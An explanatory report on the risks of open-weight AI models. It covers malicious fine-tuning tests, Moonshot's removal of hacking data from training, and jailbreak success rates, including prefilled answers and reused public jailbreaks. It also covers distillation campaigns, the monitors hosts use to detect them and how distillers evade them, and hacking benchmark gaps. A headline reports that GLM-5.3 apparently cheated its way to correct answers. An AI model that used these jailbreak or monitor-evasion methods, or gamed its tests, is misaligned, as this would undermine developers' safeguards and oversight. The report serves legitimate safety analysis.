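A developer that doubts its safeguards will last can test how dangerous a model would be without them before releasing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the researchers called malicious fine-tuning. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and then tried to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

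For biology, OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some of the biology tests, but OpenAI did not think the release would substantially advance what was already available, and it released the weights.

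This kind of test assumes the safeguards will fail, which is realistic. It also measures marginal risk directly, by comparing the tampered model with what attackers could already download. OpenAI has more skill and computing power for reinforcement learning than almost any attacker, so its attempt was probably better than most criminals could manage. But the test only covers what was possible in August 2025, and people will keep attaching better harnesses to gpt-oss and fine-tuning it with newer methods. OpenAI also set the threshold for "High" itself and judged its own model against it.

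According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues tried a version of data filtering for gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of filtering matter a lot, and developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how. In the studies so far, they see filtering work best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics or attitudes such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where dangerous and useful skills overlap heavily.

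### Kimi K3.1 Pro: taking hacking out of a programmer

Moonshot AI supplied some evidence on that question on October 23, 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of the Kimi K3 model it had released in July. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that the weights were out by November 5. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's improvement over K3 to much more post-training, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7%, just below the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

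The model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general text used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general programming work.

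Moonshot then did something that developers seldom do and measured the model with and without the removal. It built a test from recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, a widely used system for running web programs. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to get the program to run code of the model's choosing, with the usual defences switched on. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

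| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (the released model) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, and the released model kept 47.7 of those points, or about five-sixths.

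An attacker can also make up some of the difference by trying again. Under the unrealistic assumption that every task is equally hard and each attempt is independent, the unfiltered model's 90.5% success within three attempts means about 54% on each attempt, and the released model's 81.0% means about 43%. The released model would then need four or five attempts to match the unfiltered model's result in three. In reality, some tasks may be beyond the released model however many attempts it gets.

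The most likely reason so much hacking ability survived is that writing an exploit is mostly programming. The model has to read a large body of unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unexpected input, write an exploit, and fix it when it fails. It practises the same skills when it repairs ordinary bugs. Many security flaws are ordinary bugs, and fixing one takes much the same reasoning as exploiting it. Moonshot could remove exercises labelled as security, but it had to keep debugging exercises to sell a programming model.

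Two other explanations could account for part of the result. Moonshot cut security data only from the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro still had whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. That knowledge wasn't enough for K3 to do well, but a model that programs much better may be able to use it. The filter may also have missed some material, since a forum discussion of memory errors can teach much about exploitation without mentioning it. To separate these effects, a developer would have to remove security text from the start of training, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, and few would pay to train a model of this size twice.

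Knowledge of dangerous pathogens is largely made up of particular facts that a programmer or a novelist never needs, so a developer can leave it out with little effect on other users. Hacking, by contrast, draws on general skill, so in a model meant to excel at code, filtering may hold back specialised tricks but probably not the ability as a whole.

All of these scores come from Moonshot, which hasn't published the test. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the results. Moonshot had some reason to present the removal as effective and the model as strong. The comparison between its own two builds is the most trustworthy, because any quirk of the test affects both. The comparison with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is less certain, but it helps show what the removal achieved. If that model really scored 85.7%, anyone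 who found the released Kimi too weak could already download the DeepSeek model instead, and the removal denied attackers at most the difference between 85.7% and 90.5%. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights.

Moonshot also trained Kimi K3.1 Pro to refuse harmful requests. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). In May, FAR.AI had reported similar results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every direct harmful request but complied 98% to 100% of the time when the testers used three simple jailbreaks (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security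 Stress Test*).

The 0.3% seems to clash with AISI's finding that Kimi refused none of its cyber-range tasks, probably because the requests were very different. FAR.AI asked for help with attacks, whereas an exercise on a simulated network looks a lot like legitimate security testing. A model that refused all such work would be useless to defenders, so even a refusal that nobody could remove might not stop a hacker who presented an attack as security testing.

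### Why nobody can patch a released copy

Some hosted models also have weak refusals. FAR.AI jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's hosted service, without changing the weights, and the slowest of the three jailbreaks took about two and a half hours of work. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four hosted models and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

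Flaws are harder to fix in open-weight models than in models the developer hosts. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 covered every copy at once because Anthropic ran them all. A developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that the correction works only for people who choose to install it. A hospital or a bank might install it, but someone who downloaded the model to attack a hospital will keep the old file, which still works and never needs to contact the developer. If the developer had built in an expiry date or a compulsory update, the attacker could delete that along with the other safeguards.

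Developers don't always fix known jailbreaks in the next version of a model. The fastest jailbreak against DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 15 minutes because its text was already on social media. Somebody had written it for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and Struppek and colleagues used it unchanged. DeepSeek could still block that text on its own servers, but not where others run the model.

A safeguard built into published weights therefore has to withstand every attack that anyone invents for as long as the model is worth using, whereas an external classifier only has to withstand known attacks, because its host can replace it when people discover new ones. TAR was published in 2024, and within two years researchers had bypassed it both by changing the fine-tuning and by using attacks that require no fine-tuning. If a developer had relied on TAR to protect a dangerous model in 2024, every copy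 downloaded that year would now be open to both kinds of attack.

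## Experiments and allegations about copying by distillation

An outsider can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation as a cheap way to pass skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Much of it is legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute in 2026 was about companies accused of secretly distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. If this is easy, any hosted model can be used to train a substitute that lacks its safeguards.

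### How distillation works

The student's maker does three things:

1. It writes or collects prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as thousands of programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It can throw out bad ones, for example by running each program and keeping those that work.
3. It trains the student to predict the saved answers, one token at a time.

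Take a prompt q and a saved answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_L. The training loss, which the maker tries to reduce, is

L(θ) = −[log P_θ(y₁ | q) + log P_θ(y₂ | q, y₁) + … + log P_θ(y_L | q, y₁, …, y_{L−1})]

Here θ is the student's weights, and each P_θ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token given a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given a 1% chance adds 4.6. Training adjusts θ to lower the total over all the saved answers. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), which proposes a defence against copying, says people widely use this form of the loss when they have only the teacher's text.

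The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 2015, copies more than text. At each position the student learns the teacher's probability for every token v in the vocabulary, using the loss

−Σ_v P_teacher(v) · log P_θ(v)

Suppose the teacher gives "rises" a 60% chance, "falls" 30% and everything else 10%. A saved answer contains only the word the teacher happened to pick, while the full probabilities show that "falls" was a serious candidate. Hosts don't give customers these probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this makes the technical form of distillation impossible with their models. A distiller could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but that takes far more queries.

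Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) explains that such answers teach the student how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. A distiller can also have the teacher score the student's own answers, then use those scores to train the student by reinforcement learning.

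Small student models copy some abilities much better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters, and for students trained on its answers. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but 49.1% on hard science questions, against R1's 71.5%.

### Why the safeguards stay behind

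The student model learns only what its developer puts in the training data. A company that wants to copy Claude's programming skill sends it programming problems, which Claude has little reason to refuse, so the data contains few refusals. The company can delete those, as Eric Hartford did with refusals in ChatGPT's answers in 2023. External safeguards affect the student even less. When a classifier on Anthropic's servers blocks an answer, the company gets one fewer training example, and the student doesn't learn to refuse that request.

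The student model also has knowledge from its own pretraining. Training it on well-reasoned answers about permitted subjects may help it use its existing knowledge of forbidden ones.

Anthropic warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. This fairly describes the copying, but the distilled model's developer can still add safeguards afterwards, such as the refusals that Moonshot trained into Kimi K3.1 Pro.

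### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic published that warning on February 23, along with an accusation that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What tied them to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
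| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, use of tools, control of a computer, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic says the companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

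Anthropic's statement summarises the evidence without reproducing the logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the findings to argue for chip export limits it already supported. However, it gave specific grounds for each attribution and said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of similar conduct the same month.

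The US government took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports on a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a bigger campaign than any of the first three. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* gives its alleged size as 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over six weeks. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba didn't answer Chen and Zhang's request for comment.

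On July 22, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between routes of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia processors in Thailand. According to CyberScoop, he gave no details of how the government knew about the distillation. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the charges "entirely unfounded" (Nusca, 2026, *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI's growing 'industrial distillation' problem*). Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop, and Reuters, cited by Quartz, reported that the company had not answered requests for comment.

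China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusation. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry's spokesperson said the charge lacked evidence and pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. The spokesperson added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, so the American complaint was a double standard. The ministry did not name any of these companies or give evidence for this claim.

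The dates support the ministry's point about timing, at least for Fable 5. Because of the recall in June, Fable 5 had been generally available for less than three weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. That is far too little time for copying to account for most of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, since MiniMax apparently changed targets in a day. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for much longer.

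In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not say it directed them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

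The agencies were much more specific than Kratsios about targets and methods. Together, the allegations make it likely that large-scale copying took place. But a count of exchanges measures how much text a company collected, not how much its model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

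### How much of the ability comes from copying

Anthropic and the US agencies think distillation contributed a lot to Chinese labs' progress. Anthropic wrote that the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, the best-known evidence of Chinese efficiency, because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. A commentary in Just Security likewise concludes that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

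Interconnects is more sceptical and doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the companies' post-training. It calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a new flagship model. For Moonshot and MiniMax it assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly MiniMax's. That much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training; the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an openly documented American model, came to about 20 billion tokens. But training on copied answers sometimes makes a model worse, and finding out which answers help is itself a research problem.

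DeepSeek's share may matter a little more than that. At the same number of tokens per exchange, it would come to 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion, so a data set of this size can teach a smaller model a good deal about reasoning, even if it would hardly affect a flagship model.

Distillation also saves computing power, because the teacher's developer has already paid to train the teacher. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes a poorer lab's computing go several times further, but probably not ten times. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch treats that saving as an upper bound, since distillation was only part of how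 Olmo was trained. The savings can be much larger for a company that wants one narrow ability. That matters for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with hacking doesn't need the student to match its teacher at other tasks.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from its own attempts, so distilling another model's answers can't replace them. The student model's developer has to build the exercises and pay for the attempts, which account for most of the computing cost of this training, according to Interconnects. It credits the Chinese labs with excellent systems for this work.

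GLM-5.3 is a good example of how far a company can get without copying the strongest model. It came close to Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws, yet Mythos Preview was never on public sale, so Z.ai could hardly have collected millions of its answers. If the agencies are right, answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus may have made GLM-5.3 better at programming. But its practice on cyber tasks during post-training is a more plausible source of the final improvement to Mythos-level hacking.

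Nobody has retrained Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 without the allegedly copied data, so its exact contribution is unknown. It probably made the models cheaper and let them come out some months sooner. Stopping all distillation would therefore delay imitations, but companies with this much skill and computing power would still produce them.

### Whether a host's safeguards limit the copies

Safeguards on a model could make a distilled copy less dangerous, because a distiller can't train on answers it never received. Kimi K3 seemed to fit this idea, doing well on general tests but scoring less than half as high as the leading US models on an exploit benchmark. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot had trained K3 largely on Claude's programming and general-knowledge answers, while Anthropic's classifiers had kept advanced hacking out of the data. The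 government institutes that ran the tests had switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the tests measured abilities that a distiller would rarely have seen.

The news site drew this inference itself, and the institutes did not endorse it. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, expects the opposite. He told CyberScoop that copying a model that can reason about software weaknesses also copies that skill.

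A simpler explanation is that K3 hadn't had enough practice. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test, even though Moonshot had removed security examples from its later training. The lack of examples caused by blocked answers therefore probably explains only a small part of K3's weakness.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence, though it concerns chemistry. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safeguarded model's permitted answers could make an open-weight model more dangerous. They fine-tuned open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then evaluated them on eight tasks about chemical weapons.

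They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

share recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

W is the open-weight model's score before training, F is its score afterwards, and S is the hosted model's score with its safeguards bypassed. If W is 2, S is 4 and F is 2.78, the trained model has recovered 39% of the gap between W and S.

The actual result for Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was also about 39%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it was 25%. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open-weight model's own answers did little or made the models worse, so the gain seems to have come from the hosted model.

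By limiting the distiller to permitted material, the safeguards removed about a third of the gain. In a separate comparison, harmless answers recovered 33.7% of the gap, while harmful answers recovered 50.9%. A better teacher more than made up for that loss: with permitted answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model recovered 71.1%. That figure still measures progress towards the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't mean that Llama came close to Opus.

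Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested the system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks in Anthropic's bug bounty. Its classifiers refused 99.92% of the researchers' first set of questions, although these were harmless. The researchers then collected answers to other harmless questions, and these answers worked about as well as those from a model without the classifiers. Each answer was harmless, so a filter that checks answers one at a time for harm would find none.

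Harmless questions close to the dangerous subject recovered the largest share of the gap, while biology questions recovered 17% and questions from a more distant branch of chemistry 11%. Kaunismaa and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since a host would only need to restrict a limited area. But that area includes a lot of ordinary chemistry, and students and manufacturers would lose access to it too.

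These percentages don't measure anyone's ability to make a weapon, because another AI model did the scoring and nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory. The scoring model agreed with human experts on 88% of paired answers but caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. The open-weight models in the study were also well behind those of late 2026.

No one has repeated the experiment for hacking. Permitted programming help is probably even closer to exploit writing than harmless chemistry is to weapons chemistry, so a host's safeguards may do less to limit how much hacking ability distillers can copy. The safeguards can keep worked examples of attacks away from distillers, but withholding the general skill would make the model useless to programmers.

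### Finding the accounts

Hosts can try to stop distillers before they collect much data by looking for unusual prompts and for accounts that share payment methods, internet addresses or timing. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what a host can still do when a distiller has removed every other link between its accounts and only their prompts are left to check.

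Ordinary users also behave alike, which makes distillers harder to detect. Students in a class may send in the same homework problem, and a company may run one script from several accounts. Khilar's monitor therefore looks for groups whose questions are more alike than those of the most closely matched ordinary users in past weeks. He tested it by adding 50 simulated distiller accounts to records of real chatbot conversations.

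Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. The group monitor caught simple ones in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. When the distillers padded their traffic with ordinary questions, a modified version still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks. Evasion also made the copying less effective. Khilar trained a small student model on each campaign's answers, and the campaigns that escaped every detector gave it at most 42% of the ability that an easily detected campaign did.

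Better disguise mostly buys the distiller time. If D measures how far a week with a campaign differs from a normal week, and α is the false-alarm rate the host will accept, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

That is about nine weeks when α is 1% and D is 0.5, and halving D doubles the time. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba lasted six weeks.

Detection was also easier in these tests than it might be in practice, because distillers held 14% to 50% of the accounts the monitor examined. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. When distillers held 2.5% or less of the accounts, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. The monitor learned to treat slowly growing campaigns as normal. Customers who spread a routine test of the model over several accounts set off one detector in about 80% of weeks. Monitoring works better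 as a supplement to other evidence. A host that already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts could find nearly all the rest, though this test assumed that it also knew the campaign's size.

A distiller can avoid most of this by using questions that real people asked. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a digest of press coverage, describes companies that silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude or bought transcripts from resellers. Relayed requests can look exactly like ordinary use because real customers wrote them. A distiller who buys transcripts doesn't need to contact the host, and Martindale considers this route harder to stop than direct querying (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

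Anthropic reported in October that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%, though its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls this "early evidence". A 90% cut to a campaign of 13 million exchanges would still leave 1.3 million, which is plenty for copying a narrow ability. Kaunismaa and colleagues used only about 5,000 answers for most of their experiments. A criminal group using their method would send too few questions to look like an industrial campaign, and all of the questions would be harmless.

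### Making the answers less useful

Hosts can also hide a model's reasoning, which is the most useful part of an answer for training a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. Distillers responded by asking models to reconstruct it. Anthropic describes prompts from DeepSeek that gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the step-by-step reasoning behind it. The result may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but it can still be good training material. Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest users of a way to check an answer.

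Decoy data is meant to contaminate what the distiller collects. Libon and colleagues explain that the Claude Code leak in March showed how Anthropic did this: its servers silently added descriptions of invented tools to some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. Once the code leaked, though, distillers knew what to look for, and removing invented tools from a data set is easy. Decoys therefore depend heavily on secrecy, and a leak of harness code can make them much less effective. Anthropic can invent new ones, but the NSA, CISA and the FBI report that the Chinese companies test the data they collect for such countermeasures.

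A more ambitious approach rewords every answer so that people can still use it but a student model learns badly from it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the aim as reducing the student's accuracy by more than a large amount δ while reducing the teacher's by no more than a small amount ε.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a leading method of this kind. The host doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a stand-in. Before the teacher chooses each token, the method estimates which choices would most harm the stand-in's training and makes them more likely. A setting called λ controls how much more likely. In the range that Libon and colleagues studied, students lost about 40% of their accuracy on school mathematics problems, while the teacher lost about 20%, which is already a large loss for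 honest customers.

Libon and colleagues then tested simple countermeasures that a distiller could use. The altered answers often repeated themselves, and deleting the repetitions before training recovered much of the lost accuracy. At the defence's weaker settings, sending twice as many queries and asking again after wrong answers recovered almost all of it. The distiller could do still better on services that let customers write the start of an answer. Starting each answer with the word "First" added about five percentage points, and with enough queries it nearly cancelled the defence at every setting they studied. Anthropic has removed this feature from its newer models, but DeepSeek still offers it.

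Newer defences may last longer. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that changes to the style of answers still harmed student models after an automatic paraphraser had reworded the text. Real distillers can also rewrite the answers with a modern language model, which is a much harder test.

The three US agencies recommend that hosts subtly alter their answers only for suspected distillers, without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. This would spare most customers, but The Next Web objects that those wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Khilar's results make that a serious concern, because a company testing Claude before buying it can look exactly like a company copying it.

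## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail

Whether a company copies a hosted model's answers or does all the training itself, attackers get a substitute only when an open-weight model reaches the ability they need. Evaluators estimate how long that takes by giving both kinds of model the same tasks. They then find when a hosted model first scored at least as high as the open-weight one:

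gap = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first hosted model to reach its score

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, on November 18, 2025, with 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, so if Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, the measured gap would have been more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so a gap calculated from any single model is very rough.

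Averages over several models are steadier than comparisons of single models. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. It compares this 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so points don't convert consistently into months. The average had been around three months in October 2025, according to Epoch's list of measurements, *Open-weight models*.

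All these figures measure how old the abilities of the newest open-weight models are, not how long attackers will have to wait for the abilities of today's best hosted models.

### Hacking tests in the summer of 2026

AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking in July 2026. It gave models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as breaking cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years of experience. Models had five attempts at each task. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

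AISI also ran the models ten times each on a cyber range called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble keeping a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2.

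AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it had far fewer ranges.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result on hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6, four months older. CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, a way of scoring exams that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each candidate. This allows it to compare models that took different sets of tests. On its scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

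new odds = old odds × 10^(points gained / 400)

If a model solves a task half the time, a model rated 200 points higher would solve it about 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%.

Epoch's cyber index gives a longer gap. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index in October but only equalled hosted models from six to seven months earlier, in early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Yet GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests on browser flaws. A model can nearly match another on one kind of task and still be months behind it on an average of many kinds.

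The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. It had first seen a similar pattern in GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025.

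### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released. They used ExploitBench's 41 Chrome flaws and gave some credit for crashing the program, more for reading and changing its memory, and the most for making it run code of the attacker's choosing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 a score of 32%. The best US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 earned all of its credit from the earlier stages and never got the program to run its code, while the best US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

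Partial credit probably also explains why Z.ai and Anthropic reported such different ExploitBench scores for similar models. Anthropic counted only complete attacks, which gave Mythos Preview 14%. CAISI counted every stage and gave the same model 57.2%. Z.ai's figure of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 looks much more like a score that counts every stage, so it doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 could fully exploit half the flaws.

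On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models had finished it in six and seven of ten.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range in April, succeeding in three of ten runs. K3 caught up in just over three months if one completion is enough, but it hadn't caught up if the standard is a full exploit against Chrome. Criminals who can afford many attempts may care most about the date of a model's first completion, which a gap based on average scores would not show.

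K3.1 Pro followed in October, and AISI compared it with Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with better defences than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the new ranges in detail.

- **Doing Life** is a small corporate network with antivirus software on every machine, weaker login methods switched off and signed traffic. The attacker starts inside and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 step 19. These are the attempts in which Kimi finished three times and Mythos 5 twice.
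- **Doing Life Advanced** starts the attacker outside, without a password and with one vulnerable website to aim at. The machines have current security updates and accounts have fewer privileges. Kimi finished once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished, though its best attempt reached step 21 and the two models' averages were similar.
- **Zero Energy** has no deliberately planted route in, and security reviewers found none. Each model failed in all 12 of its attempts.

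Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the models' similar average progress is better evidence that they are comparable.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, or nearly five months if measured to the release of its weights. AISI therefore concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. It also noted that Mythos 5 was typical of the best hosted models in June but isn't Anthropic's most capable model.

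OpenAI's newest models were already well ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into that network in every completed run. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best current hosted models in 2027. A lag of four to seven months would put that in the first half of 2027 or soon after.

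### What attackers pay and what models refuse

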